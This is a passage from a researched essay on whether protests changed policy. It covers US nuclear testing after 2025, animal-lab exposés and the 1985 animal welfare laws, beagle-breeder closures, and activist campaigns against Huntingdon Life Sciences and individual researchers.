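Daniel Ellsberg is one possible link between the protests and weapons policy. A decade after his arrest at Livermore, he gave officials in the new Clinton administration a memo by von Hippel against testing. Von Hippel thinks this may be why O'Leary invited him, although he had also met her at a dinner. Without von Hippel, Kidder might not have been there either. But Ellsberg had been famous since 1971 and could probably have reached those officials even if he had never protested at Livermore.

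The Nevada protests have a somewhat better claim to have changed policy, because Kopetski went from them to leading the fight against testing in Congress. They were also held at the test site, and they demanded something Congress could grant.

### Testing policy since October 2025

The 1993 moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted, but it no longer has much legal protection. The 1992 law's ban on testing ends if another country tests after September 1996, and India and Pakistan did so in 1998. Since then, the moratorium has depended on presidents choosing to keep it, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains.

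At the end of October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered tests of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions, and his energy secretary soon said that none were planned for the time being. Republic World (2026) reported that in March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out full-scale explosions. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported that in August another State Department official said suspected secret Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing. NNSA (2026) announced that an underground blast in Nevada on 30 September used only chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of other countries'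 nuclear tests.

The nearly $3 billion budget request for Livermore that Kelley and Yundt cited is part of a wider rise in weapons spending. The administration wants $27.44 billion for weapons work nationwide in fiscal year 2027, 35% more than Congress approved in regular funding for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

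The US government aims to be able to conduct a nuclear test within two to three years of a president's order. Some of the strongest arguments against testing now come from people who ran the weapons laboratories. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia, says that very low-yield tests would provide extra information but that stewardship does not need them. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos in 1993 and attended O'Leary's meeting when his laboratory wanted six tests. In November 2025 he argued that a return to testing would help Russia and China catch up, because the United States has conducted more tests than either and has much better computer simulations.

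## How did undercover exposés of animal laboratories change the law?

Opponents of animal experiments won stronger federal protection for laboratory animals in 1985, after activists secretly photographed one laboratory and stole videotapes from another. The images probably explain much of the timing. But the new rules regulated experiments without banning any, and Congress wanted the research to continue.

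### The museum's cats

In 1976 Henry Spira, a New York schoolteacher who had been active in the labour and civil rights movements, began a campaign against one set of experiments at the American Museum of Natural History. Researchers there had spent years studying how damage to cats' brains and senses changed their sexual behaviour. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of American medical research, paid for the work. Spira used freedom of information law to get the details, and protesters picketed the museum at weekends for more than a year. Ed Koch, then a congressman, toured the laboratory and reported that taxpayers had spent $435,000 on research into questions such as how brain-damaged cats behaved towards rabbits. The experiments ended in 1977.

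Spira had chosen his target well, because the museum needed the goodwill of visiting families and the research was hard to explain to them. His demand was also easy to grant, since the museum could close one laboratory without accepting that animals have rights. In 1980 he asked in a full-page newspaper advertisement how many rabbits Revlon blinded "for beauty's sake". The cosmetics company soon agreed to pay for research into other ways of testing its products, but neither campaign changed the law.

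### The monkeys of Silver Spring

In May 1981 Alex Pacheco, a student in Washington, volunteered as a research assistant at the Institute for Behavioral Research in Silver Spring, Maryland. A year earlier he had helped found People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which was still little more than a group of friends. He wanted to see an animal laboratory from the inside, and picked this one from a list of those funded by the government because it was the closest to his home.

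Edward Taub, the psychologist in charge, cut the sensory nerves from a monkey's arm so that the animal could no longer feel it. He then trained the monkey to use the numb arm, sometimes by putting the other arm in a sling. Taub believed that monkeys stopped using a numb limb because they had learned not to, and he hoped to find a way to retrain people after a stroke.

Pacheco found 17 monkeys in a windowless room, each alone in a wire cage about 18 inches wide. Monkeys often bite an arm they can't feel, and he counted 39 deformed or missing fingers among the 17. In his chapter of *In Defense of Animals* (1985), he described them picking at scraps that had fallen into the waste trays of cages nobody had cleaned properly for months. He took photographs at night and brought in scientists and veterinarians as witnesses. One veterinarian agreed that the place was very dirty but thought the monkeys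 looked well fed.

Police raided the laboratory on 11 September, watched by reporters whom PETA had tipped off, and prosecutors charged Taub with 17 counts of cruelty. Taub said the laboratory had been clean when he went on holiday in August. He accused Pacheco of neglecting the animals while he was away and of staging some of the photographs, which Pacheco denied. Taub also argued that a bandage would make a monkey attack its numb arm, and other researchers who had worked with such animals supported him. But NIH officials later reported that monkeys in their care had not developed comparable wounds after the same surgery.

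A judge convicted Taub on six counts, and a jury at a second trial cleared him of all but one, which concerned veterinary care for a monkey named Nero. The Court of Appeals of Maryland overturned that conviction in *Taub v. State* (1983) without deciding whether Taub had neglected Nero. The judges held that Maryland's cruelty law did not apply to research under a federal programme, an argument nobody had raised at the trials. They reasoned that federal rules already covered the laboratory and that the Department of Agriculture could inspect it.

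The ruling cleared Taub but gave activists a reason to go to Congress. If state cruelty law did not apply to a federally funded laboratory, only stricter federal rules could protect the animals there.

PETA fought for custody of the monkeys until 1991 and lost. Before veterinarians killed the last of them, researchers examined several of the animals' brains and found that areas which normally receive signals from the hand were responding to the face instead. This was important evidence that an adult brain can reorganise itself. Taub later developed a treatment in which therapists restrain a stroke patient's good arm and have the patient practise with the weak one for hours a day. The value of the research does not excuse the conditions in which Pacheco said he found the monkeys.

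### The Pennsylvania tapes

Over the Memorial Day weekend of 1984, members of the underground Animal Liberation Front broke into Thomas Gennarelli's head injury laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Animal research protested* (1994), they vandalised it and stole more than 60 hours of videotape showing experiments on baboons. This time the researchers could not say that an activist had staged the pictures, because they had filmed the experiments themselves. According to Thompson's *Unnecessary Fuss*, Pacheco cut the tapes into a half-hour film of the same name. Some of its most damaging scenes showed researchers joking about injured animals.

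The film reached several of the university's law professors, who asked to meet Gennarelli. *Dialogue on Animal Research* (1985), a transcript in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, records his defence. He said that Americans suffered about two million head and brain injuries a year, about 50,000 of them fatal, and that the death rate from serious ones had barely changed in fifty years. Many of the worst injuries came from the head's violent movement in car crashes, and doctors had no specific treatment for them. Gennarelli's machine reproduced this movement by jerking a helmet fixed tightly to the animal's head. He argued that earlier researchers had misunderstood concussion partly because they had deeply anaesthetised their animals.

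The university was nervous about its critics. Participants could have a copy of the recording only if they promised not to give it to broadcasters or use it to damage the university's reputation. Gary Francione, one of the law professors, asked the organiser whether he saw any problem with restricting what faculty members did with information. The organiser said he did not, but he put no such condition on the transcript.

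Charles McCarthy, who led NIH's office for protecting research subjects, wrote in the Laboratory Primate Newsletter (1985) that the activists kept the tapes from his investigators for nearly a year. The investigators received about 80 hours of tape on 23 May 1985. By mid-July they had watched most of it as many as five times and documented the treatment of 47 animals.

In July 1985 protesters occupied an NIH office for 77 hours. On 18 July Margaret Heckler, the secretary of health and human services, ordered NIH to suspend funding for the research they opposed. Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that about 70 demonstrators declared victory and ended their sit-in.

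The stolen tapes mattered more than the sit-in, since investigators called them the principal evidence in the case. The Laboratory Primate Newsletter noted that many people concluded Heckler had acted only to placate the protesters, and the timing does suggest that. But by then she also had a preliminary report from investigators who had spent nearly two months on the tapes, so NIH might well have suspended the grant without the sit-in, perhaps a few weeks later.

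The Agriculture Department fined the university $4,000. PETA's *Unnecessary Fuss* credits the group's exposé with ending all government funding for the experiments. That seems fair for the work on baboons, but in April 1991, after outside experts had reviewed his plans, NIH gave Gennarelli a new grant to study head injuries in pigs.

### What Congress required

Congress passed two laws in the last weeks of 1985. One, the Health Research Extension Act, required each institution that took money from NIH or another federal health agency to have a committee review its care and use of animals. The government could suspend grants to institutions that broke the rules.

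The second law, part of a large farm bill, amended the Animal Welfare Act, which the Agriculture Department enforced. Congress had passed the original act in 1966, after Life magazine published photographs of starving dogs at a dealer's premises. The amendments also required laboratories to have a review committee, with at least one veterinarian and one member from outside the institution, that would inspect them twice a year. Researchers had to give animals drugs for pain unless they could justify withholding them on scientific grounds, and had to consider alternatives to any painful procedure. The Silver Spring monkeys had had only the wires of their cages to sit on, and the department now had to write standards for housing that would promote the "psychological well-being" of primates, as well as standards for exercising dogs.

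However, the amendments barred the department from interfering in the design of research, so inspectors could object to dirty cages but had no power to object to an experiment because it was pointless. Most laboratory animals also remained outside the act, because the department did not count rats and mice as animals under it, and McCarthy estimated that they made up around 90% of research animals. NIH's policy covered them, but only in research that federal health agencies supported, so a company that tested its products on mice without federal health money did not have to follow either set of rules. Activists later tried to make the department include rats and mice, and Congress responded in 2002 by amending the act to exclude those bred for research.

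The department took until 1991 to finish its new standards. It then let each laboratory write its own plan for exercising dogs and keeping primates occupied. Animal welfare groups challenged this in court for years.

### Did the exposés bring about the laws?

PETA says in *The Silver Spring Monkeys* that its investigation led to the additions to the Animal Welfare Act. The dates partly support this. A House subcommittee held hearings on animal research in October 1981, a month after the police raid, and in 1983 Senator Bob Dole of Kansas introduced a bill to strengthen the act. Activists did not steal the Pennsylvania tapes until 1984, so the tapes can't have inspired Dole's bill, though they may have helped it pass.

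Representative George Brown of California sponsored the House version in 1985. That October, the Laboratory Primate Newsletter reported that activists had been putting Congress under growing pressure all year, but said it was unclear what effect the sit-in would have or whether Congress was still receptive to another animal bill. In early 1986, the newsletter reported that the farm bill had become law with the amendments in it.

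The tapes had less influence on the other law. By the summer of 1985 both houses had approved its animal provisions, which were acceptable to researchers and very similar to rules that NIH planned to introduce on 1 November. NIH had inspected about 18 institutions since 1983. In an issue dated two days before Heckler's decision, the NIH Record (1985) reported on visits to a random sample of smaller institutions to see how they would cope with a stricter policy. Congress was largely writing into law what NIH had already begun to do. Silver Spring may still have influenced the law by embarrassing NIH into reforming itself, because the agency had funded Taub's laboratory.

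Congress stated its motives most clearly in the amendments to the Animal Welfare Act, which list several reasons for passing them, such as avoiding needlessly repeating experiments. The last reason was that meeting public concern about laboratory animals would help ensure that research continued to progress. The sponsors therefore acknowledged that public concern had moved them, but they offered the law partly as a way to protect research from that concern.

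That concern had many sources. Older welfare groups, such as Christine Stevens's Animal Welfare Institute, had lobbied for stricter rules long before PETA existed. Their lobbyists could benefit from the stolen tapes without having taken part in the theft, and may have looked more reasonable than the people who had. This would be a radical flank effect that helped the moderates. The account is plausible, but we can't know what would have happened in 1985 without the burglary.

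### Protection or permission?

Some of the best evidence that laboratories improved comes from the neuroscientist David Hubel, who had little sympathy for the activists. In 1991 he defended both Taub's and Gennarelli's research and said that the people involved were not cruel. But he also wrote that standards of animal care in those days had been lax in a way that would hardly be conceivable any more.

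Scientists also complained about what the changes cost them. In a 1989 Los Angeles Times report, *Medical Field Defends Use of Animals in Lab*, a panel of doctors and researchers claimed that scientists had to spend 30% of their research money on better security and the new federal rules. The figure combines the cost of burglar alarms with the cost of larger cages, and the panel was campaigning against the activists, so it is a poor guide to what the law cost. But it suggests that researchers found the rules more than a formality.

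Francione became a leading thinker among abolitionists, who want to end all animal experiments. He argues that welfare laws treat animals as property and forbid only suffering that serves no human purpose, and that this makes people more comfortable using animals.

The law Maryland passed after the Taub case gives him some support. Legislators declared that they intended to protect animals in federally funded research from cruelty, in what became Section 10-602 of the Maryland Code's criminal law. But Section 10-603 exempts any research that follows a plan approved by one of the committees required under federal law, so a researcher's own institution can authorise something that would otherwise risk prosecution. However, a researcher who neglects animals in a way the committee never approved loses the exemption, so the animals have more protection than the court left them with in 1983.

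Much therefore depends on whether the committees do their job. The Agriculture Department's inspector general reported in 2005 and again in 2014 that some of them did not adequately review or monitor experiments. For a 2001 study in Science, the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog asked 50 university committees for three recent research proposals each, then had a second committee review each proposal without knowing the first committee's decision. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict.

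That finding is troubling because it means a proposal's fate may depend on who happens to read it. The committees can still be useful, since a researcher who expects colleagues to ask about pain relief may plan for it in advance. But neither the audits nor the experiment could measure how much the animals suffered, which is what welfare advocates and abolitionists most need to know.

### The beagle breeders

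Activists have recently had more success against companies that breed dogs for laboratories. In 2021 a PETA investigator worked undercover for several months at Envigo's beagle farm in Cumberland, Virginia, and federal inspectors recorded dozens of violations there. The Justice Department sued in May 2022, and agents seized more than 400 dogs that needed urgent care. Envigo's parent company closed the farm, and about 4,000 beagles went to shelters and new homes. In 2024 two Envigo companies pleaded guilty to federal crimes in a settlement worth more than $35 million, compared with Taub's $500 fine after his second trial.

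Ridglan Farms in Wisconsin took longer to close. *What does the end of Ridglan Farm's beagle breeding operation mean* (Martin and Thomas, 2026) ranks it as the country's second-largest beagle breeding operation. Activists broke in and took three dogs in 2017. Prosecutors charged them but dropped the case in 2024, shortly before the trial. The activists then persuaded a judge to appoint a special prosecutor to investigate the farm. According to the Associated Press's *Beagle breeding farm to shutter for good* (2026), the prosecutor found that Ridglan was performing eye procedures that violated state veterinary standards. The company denied mistreating animals but agreed in October 2025 to give up its breeding licence by July 2026, and so avoided felony charges.

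World Animal News' *Ridglan Farms To End Beagle Sales, Leaving A Loophole For Continued Testing* warned that under the deal the company might go on using dogs in its own research. In March 2026 protesters broke in again and took 30 dogs. On 18 April about 1,000 people marched on the farm, some carrying saws and sledgehammers, according to a police statement in the Investigative Journalism Bureau's *Controversial dog breeder Ridglan set to release 1,500 dogs* (2026). Police used tear gas and pepper spray to drive them back. That month a Florida rescue group, Big Dog Ranch Rescue, bought about 1,500 of the beagles for an undisclosed price, and in June it announced that Ridglan would close for good. CBS News' *Thousands of beagles bred for research get a new life* (2026) reported that the last 155 dogs left in August.

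The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *Controversial breeder Ridglan donates remaining dogs to rescue, reportedly to close doors* (2026) quotes Jenny McQueen, an activist whom police pepper-sprayed in April, crediting "determined pressure" for the closure. She is probably right about the campaign as a whole, since the special prosecutor's investigation grew out of the 2017 break-in. The effect of the 2026 crowds is harder to judge, because Ridglan had agreed to give up its licence months before they arrived. The Center for Humane Economy's *Ridglan Farms to Cease Operations* (2026) dates the group's private talks about buying the dogs to February, before either of that year's mass protests. Most of the dogs left because someone bought them, though the crowds may have hurried the company into selling and giving up its in-house research.

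Federal regulators took no enforcement action against Ridglan even though it faced nearly 500 state violations, according to CBS News, which also reported that the Agriculture Department's inspector general had repeatedly raised concerns about the oversight of dog breeders. Laboratories can still buy beagles from other breeders. UnchainedTV's *Ridglan Farms Will Shut Down, Releasing Hundreds of Beagles* (2026) reported that activists had shifted their attention to Marshall BioResources in New York State, which reportedly keeps about 16,000 beagles, roughly eight times as many as Ridglan had.

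### Replacing animal tests

Governments have meanwhile begun planning to replace some animal experiments as well as regulate them. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published a plan to phase out required animal tests for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made versions of the proteins that fight infection. NIH said the same month that it would set up an office to promote animal-free research methods. In November 2025 the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science, which aims to cut the use of dogs and primates in certain drug studies by at least 35% by 2030.

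Protest was probably not the main reason for these decisions. American officials argued that animal tests often fail to predict how a drug will affect people, and that computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue could be faster and cheaper. In 2022, Congress had already removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals, with support from both parties. One of the most effective American pressure groups, the White Coat Waste Project, appeals largely to conservatives who object, much as Koch did in 1976, to spending taxes on the experiments. In Britain, Labour had promised in its 2024 election manifesto to work towards phasing out animal testing, which suggests the party expected the idea to be popular with voters.

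Earlier campaigns did help create the alternatives these policies rely on. After Spira's advertisement, Revlon gave Rockefeller University $750,000 to look for a replacement for its rabbit test, and other cosmetics companies paid for a new centre for alternatives at Johns Hopkins University. Governments and drug companies later spent far more on such methods for their own reasons. But in 1980 few people were paying scientists to look for alternatives, and Revlon started only after Spira embarrassed it.

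## What did campaigns against individual animal researchers do to them and their work?

Campaigns against individual researchers drove a few of them out of animal research and frightened many more, but there is little sign that they reduced research overall. The best organised of these campaigns was against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British testing company. Activists pressured anyone who did business with it, and by 2001 it was close to bankruptcy. The British government helped it survive by arranging a bank account and later insurance when commercial firms were too frightened to provide them.

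### From laboratories to people's homes

In the 1970s, British activists rarely targeted researchers at home. *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019) dates the change to the early 1980s, when members of the Animal Liberation Front began to make personal threats. In the winter of 1985–86, activists calling themselves the Animal Rights Militia attacked scientists' homes with small bombs. Older organisations disliked these tactics. The British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection had already expelled the Front's supporters' group from its London offices in 1984, reportedly because of attacks on individuals.

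Activists became much more effective in the 1990s, when they began to concentrate on one business at a time. A former Animal Liberation Front prisoner, called Mark in Ellefsen and Busher (2020), *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*, recalled that he and his friends used to go "all over the place" attacking anyone they associated with animal abuse. Under the new approach, hundreds of people might picket a single breeder for months, while others went to the owners' homes or damaged their property at night. In 1997 these campaigns closed a kennel that bred beagles for laboratories, and in 1999 they closed a farm that bred cats for laboratories, after which the organisers chose a far larger target.

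### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for the companies that made them. In 1997 British television showed secretly filmed footage of its staff hitting and shaking beagle puppies. Huntingdon dismissed the workers but lost a good deal of business from drug companies, so it was already in trouble when three experienced activists, Greg Avery, Natasha Avery and Heather Nicholson, founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty in November 1999.

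The group researched the company's business links, chose targets and circulated their details to its supporters, who decided for themselves what to do. Most wrote letters or demonstrated legally, and activists held about 850 lawful demonstrations outside Huntingdon's two main British sites between 2000 and 2002. Others worked in secret, burning cars, breaking windows and threatening to harm people's children. Ellefsen and Busher found it hard to say how closely the lawful and secret activists cooperated, but later trials showed that some people had taken part in both kinds of activity.

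Many of the campaign's targets had only a slight connection with animal experiments. In March 2000 the group wrote to Huntingdon's 1,700 private investors in Britain, threatening to picket them. Hundreds sold their shares at once, according to IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001). One 70-year-old pensioner kept his shares, and found protesters outside his house with pictures of beagle puppies.

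Secondary targets like these could be easy to frighten. An activist called Dave told Ellefsen and Busher that ten protesters once went to a company's champagne reception for investors in London, where one got inside and kicked over a table. The next day Dave read in the Financial Times that terrified witnesses had described activists running through the lobby and hitting people. The company then stopped dealing with Huntingdon. By Dave's account, the newspaper had made the protest sound far worse than it was, which helped the campaign. A firm deciding whether to keep a small client had to consider what the next protesters might do, and serious attacks by other activists made that risk harder to dismiss.

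By early 2001 Huntingdon was close to collapse. The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company* reported that most of Huntingdon's backers had left, including Royal Bank of Scotland, Barclays and Credit Suisse First Boston. An American investment firm rescued the company in January, but by July it had no commercial bank in Britain and was reportedly hours from bankruptcy.

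### How the government kept the company open

The British government then arranged for Huntingdon to use a government account at the Bank of England, which normally served only government departments and commercial banks. Huntingdon did not receive a subsidy, although The Independent called the arrangement a bail-out. According to Hansard (2001), Parliament's official record, trade secretary Patricia Hewitt said that Huntingdon would have no overdraft and would pay the direct costs of the service. She added that the government did not mean to become a "supplier of last resort" for other companies in difficulty.

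Activists then put pressure on Huntingdon's other suppliers, including its insurance broker, Marsh. Marsh's British chairman resigned from the board of the English National Ballet after activists disrupted a performance of The Nutcracker, Insurance Times reported. In December 2002 Hewitt announced that her department would insure Huntingdon worldwide from its own resources (Hansard, 2002). Huntingdon paid for this too, although the government accepted that it might have to cover claims.

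Two months later the accountants Deloitte & Touche gave up Huntingdon's audit after a two-week campaign in which activists smashed office windows and went to directors' homes. According to Accountancy Age's *Huntingdon seeks audit rescue* (2003), Huntingdon considered asking the government to audit it or to let it keep the names of future auditors secret. Auditors were especially good targets because a company has to name its auditor publicly. Investors also expected Huntingdon to use one of the four largest firms, so it would have had no other firm to turn to if all four refused.

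The government's response exposed a weakness in the campaign's strategy. Activists could persuade a bank to drop Huntingdon because the company's business was worth little to the bank. Ministers had much more to lose, since they thought that letting activists close the company would damage the drug industry and medical research. The government also had no commercial business for protesters to disrupt, and providing the services that banks and insurers had withdrawn cost it fairly little.

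Ellefsen and Busher counted more than 250 companies that cut their links with Huntingdon during the campaign, but activists never again came as close to closing it as they had in 2001. Huntingdon moved its headquarters to the United States, and in 2009 its chief executive bought the company, so activists no longer had public shareholders to intimidate. The campaign declined after police arrested its founders and many other activists in 2007, and it announced in August 2014 that it was ending. Huntingdon resumed normal operations, according to Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’*.

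In February 2001 attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home, and the marketing director was assaulted on his doorstep. The drug industry's trade association recorded 135 protests or other actions that year at the homes of people linked to the company. Some people were falsely accused of being paedophiles in letters sent to their neighbours.

### The attacks in California

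Unlike Huntingdon's managers, university researchers could end the harassment by changing their own research, without asking a board or shareholders. Activists therefore had a better chance of getting what they wanted from individual scientists, although each did only a small part of the field's work.

Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used macaque monkeys to study how the brain processes visual information. His colleagues hoped this work would lead to devices that restore sight. A university spokeswoman said activists had harassed him and visited his neighbours for about two years (Erlandson, 2006, *Researcher vows to stop using animals*). Strangers also approached and frightened his young children, according to *Winners and Losers in the Animal Research Wars* (American Scientist, 2008), an essay by researchers whom activists had also targeted.

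In June 2006 the Animal Liberation Front tried to firebomb the home of Ringach's colleague Lynn Fairbanks but left the device at her 70-year-old neighbour's house, where it failed to ignite. In August Ringach sent the Front an email titled "You win", in which he promised to stop experimenting on animals and asked activists to leave his family alone.

Ringach's request suggests that he stopped because he was afraid for his family, and he did not say in his email that he had come to think his experiments were wrong. Isaac Trotts, by contrast, left Livermore after activists' documents convinced him that his job was not what he had been told. Ringach's colleagues in neurobiology went further than he did, writing in a letter to the Daily Bruin, the student newspaper, that he had been "forced to abandon" the work (*Discuss, don’t threaten, research*, 2006).

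Other researchers at the university continued their work. Edythe London studied how nicotine and other drugs affect the brain, sometimes using monkeys. In October 2007, a few weeks after a newspaper described her work, activists flooded her house and caused at least $20,000 of damage. London wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *Why I use animals in my research* that activists had said they were torn between flooding her house and burning it. She explained that she was continuing her research because her father had died from complications of nicotine dependence and she wanted to help people like him.

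On 5 February 2008 an incendiary device ignited at the front door of Edythe London, a UCLA neuroscientist. Elias Zerhouni, who directed the National Institutes of Health, condemned it as a "domestic terrorist act" in *A Statement from the NIH Director* (Zerhouni, 2008). Thirteen months later activists burned the car of another UCLA neuroscientist, David Jentsch, outside his home. Jentsch later helped organise a public defence of animal research, and in 2011 he wrote that his work on addiction "continues unabated".

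Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, were also attacked. In February 2008 six masked activists pounded on a researcher's door and allegedly assaulted her husband, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animal rights terrorism*. Before dawn on 2 August a firebomb exploded at the home of David Feldheim, an assistant professor of biology, while he, his wife and their two small children were asleep inside. The fire quickly spread through the ground floor, and the family had to climb down a ladder from an upstairs window, according to ASIS International's *Protecting Homo Sapiens* (2009).

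Ringach and London faced different threats, so his decision to stop doesn't necessarily mean he was less determined. He had small children, whom strangers had approached, while she had spent three decades on a subject that mattered to her personally. Two cases can't show which of these differences explains why only he stopped, but an activist who hoped to frighten researchers into stopping would probably learn to target parents.

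### Did the research stop or move?

The North American press office that published the Animal Liberation Front's statements claimed that the attacks had made animal research more dangerous and expensive and had reduced the number of animals at UCLA. Its evidence included the move of Fairbanks's monkey colony across the country. Jentsch responded in *“Successes of Antivivisection Activists” are delusions, at best* (2011), a post for Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research. The monkeys had gone to a primate centre at Wake Forest University in North Carolina, and Fairbanks was still studying them. She said the arrangement had allowed her to expand her research.

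The university in North Carolina said the move was meant to bring expertise together and share the animals with more scientists. That may well be true, although neither Fairbanks nor her new partners had any reason to credit the activists. Even if the attacks influenced the move, the monkeys remained in research.

Ringach said that the work he had given up was continuing, because hundreds of colleagues were doing it elsewhere. Funders can give the money to someone else, and researchers in several laboratories are usually interested in the same question. Science may still lose something, since another researcher might have different skills or ask different questions. But one scientist's departure may do very little to reduce the number of monkeys in laboratories, which is a serious problem for any campaign that works by frightening individuals.

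Nikos Logothetis, a leading neuroscientist at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, gave up primate research after activists secretly filmed in his laboratory. German television broadcast the footage in 2014, and abuse and threats followed. The next year Logothetis announced that he would finish his experiments on monkeys and then switch to rodents. In a letter to supporters, quoted in the Behind the Black blog post *Scientist abandons research due to protests and lack of support*, he complained of a "never-ending stream of abuse" and also blamed scientific organisations for reacting slowly and tolerating it.

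More than 2,000 scientists signed a motion supporting Logothetis within 48 hours, according to Science 2.0's *Militant animal rights activists have won a battle against science*. Peter Thier, the Tübingen neuroscientist who wrote it, warned that any scientist who worked with animals could become a target. By then Logothetis had decided to give up. His letter suggests that earlier support from colleagues might have made a difference, though a scientist who has just given up under pressure may feel let down by those who did not help.

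The campaign against Logothetis seemed at first to have moved his research from monkeys to rodents, but in 2020 he announced that he was leaving for a new primate research centre in Shanghai. The activists had helped to end one of Germany's best-known primate laboratories, and he went back to studying monkeys in China, where the activists had much less influence.

### How many scientists changed their work?

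*Animal research* (Cressey, 2011) has the best numbers on how often activists changed what scientists did. They come from a poll of biomedical scientists that the journal Nature carried out in January 2011. Nature emailed about 20,000 biologists, offered them a chance to win a £100 voucher, and later repeated the invitation in its regular email to readers. In all, 980 people replied, 689 of whom experimented on animals.

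Nearly a quarter of the 980 respondents said that activists had negatively affected them or someone they knew. This group included 169 people who experimented on animals, of whom 26 (about 15%) had changed the direction or practice of their research as a result. Those 26 were just under 4% of all the animal researchers who replied.

The scientists' own doubts seem to have had more effect. Of the 689 animal researchers, 107 (about 16%) had at some point had misgivings about the role of animals in their research, and 54 of them reported changing their work as a result, about twice as many as reported changing it because of activists. That is 50% of those with misgivings, compared with 15% of those "affected" by activists, but the percentages exaggerate the gap because many in the second group only knew a victim and had less reason to change anything.

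Activists could reasonably claim some credit for the misgivings too. A scientist might read a campaigner's pamphlet, begin to worry about a procedure, and later remember the decision to change it as entirely personal. The poll had no question about where the misgivings came from or exactly what people had changed, so the 26 may include both someone who stopped using monkeys and someone who only stopped putting a laboratory's address online.

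The 980 people who answered may not be typical of biomedical scientists. Fewer than 5% of those invited replied, and people whom activists had threatened may have been especially keen to do so. Others may have been too nervous to answer, even anonymously. Nature's *Scientists' attitudes to animal research* describes a separate poll of 1,682 readers as a snapshot, not meant to be a rigorous study, and the 2011 poll deserves the same caution. The 2011 poll also asked about "you or anyone you know", so dozens of colleagues could have reported the same well-known victim. The quarter who said yes therefore reflects how widely scientists felt the threat, but not how many of them activists had harmed.

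Nature's poll probably understated the effect of the campaigns, because scientists who had left research over threats and students who had chosen another career were unlikely to be on Nature's list. University leaders worried about losing students. Richard Bianco, a vice president at the University of Minnesota, where vandals had caused more than $2 million in damage, told American Scientist that the hardest thing was that people saw the attacks and "don't want to go into science". Robert Dennis of the University of Michigan warned applicants on his laboratory's website that they must be ready for "assaults from every quarter".

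The poll offers a little evidence on this question, because 291 respondents did not work with animals. Of these, 84 said that ethical concerns had influenced their choice of research. Only 5 said that activists had, though Nature put that question only to the 59 who had been affected or knew someone who had. Among people who stayed in biology, ethical concerns seem to have kept more away from animal experiments than fear of activists did, but as at Livermore, nobody knows how many people never applied.

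### What scientists felt able to say

More than 90% of respondents to Nature's poll agreed that animal experiments were essential to biomedical science. But many had doubts about particular experiments, and about a third of the animal researchers had ethical concerns about their current work. More than 70% of all respondents thought that polarised views made it hard to voice a nuanced opinion about animal research.

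Scientists who might have argued for fewer or gentler experiments were the people inside laboratories most likely to agree with at least part of what the protesters wanted, but the attacks gave them a reason to keep quiet. A researcher who criticised a colleague's experiment while masked strangers were pounding on that colleague's door might seem to be taking the strangers' side, and activists might quote the criticism in their next leaflet.

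Researchers seem to have kept this silence mainly in public. When Nature asked animal researchers whether they felt free to discuss ethical concerns with their peers or superiors, 93% said yes. Gusterson, by contrast, found that weapons scientists at Livermore rarely discussed ethics with one another. Biologists had more occasion to talk because American and British rules required ethical review of their experiments. Still, people with the most serious doubts might have been reluctant to admit, even in an anonymous poll, that they could not speak freely.

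Animal researchers had good reason to fear publicity. London wrote that she was "instantly on [her] guard" after the newspaper article about her work appeared, and activists attacked her home within weeks. Ed Walsh, who performed ear surgery on cats at a research hospital in Nebraska, received threats after PETA released an undercover activist's footage from the hospital, including a threat to kill his five-year-old son. According to American Scientist's essayists, government inspectors found PETA's accusations to be false, but the abuse continued. Walsh said that turning a car's ignition key or crossing a car park could make him anxious.

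Employers seem to have been less of an obstacle. More than half of the poll's respondents said their institution encouraged them to talk to the public about their work, and only 7% said it discouraged them.

### Why most activists held back

No British animal rights activist has killed anyone for the cause, although some have planted bombs and many have hated the people they campaigned against. Busher and colleagues used activists' memoirs and magazines and a few interviews to study why none had killed. They looked for "internal brakes", the ways members of a militant group limit one another's violence.

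Some of these restraints on violence were strategic. Activists worried that a serious injury would lose them public support, which they needed to raise donations and change the law. They also told one another that an action wasn't "worth it" if it meant prison, where they could not help animals. Ronnie Lee, who founded the Animal Liberation Front, once said that tactics, not principle, explained why it had not killed anyone.

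Other activists did think it was a matter of principle. The Front's rules required members to take every precaution against harming people or animals, and activists wrote that they had called off arson attacks because someone might get hurt. Activists who went too far could also lose support. In 1995 someone set fire to a pub while the landlord's family was upstairs, because two exporters of live animals drank there. The Front's supporters' group, which normally helped activists facing trial, narrowly voted against giving any money to the people charged.

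Activists also thought of themselves as people who prevented suffering, so violence against a person threatened that identity. Two hunt saboteurs died in confrontations with hunt supporters in the early 1990s. After the first death, activists raided the house of the man who had been driving the vehicle involved. After the second, there was a mood for revenge, but local saboteurs asked for calm and nobody retaliated. Keith Mann, a prominent activist, wondered afterwards whether not retaliating had made activists more vulnerable.

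Ellefsen and Busher interviewed twenty organisers of the Huntingdon campaign, most of whom had been to prison, and found similar reasoning. The aim was to make the company unprofitable, and for a while breaking windows and frightening investors seemed to be enough. Secret attacks were also useless without the public campaign that chose the targets, so anything that discredited the public campaign hurt everyone involved. A weakness of the study is that the interviewers did not ask directly about restraint. They inferred it from what people said about strategy, and from the fact that nobody seemed to think killing needed to be discussed.

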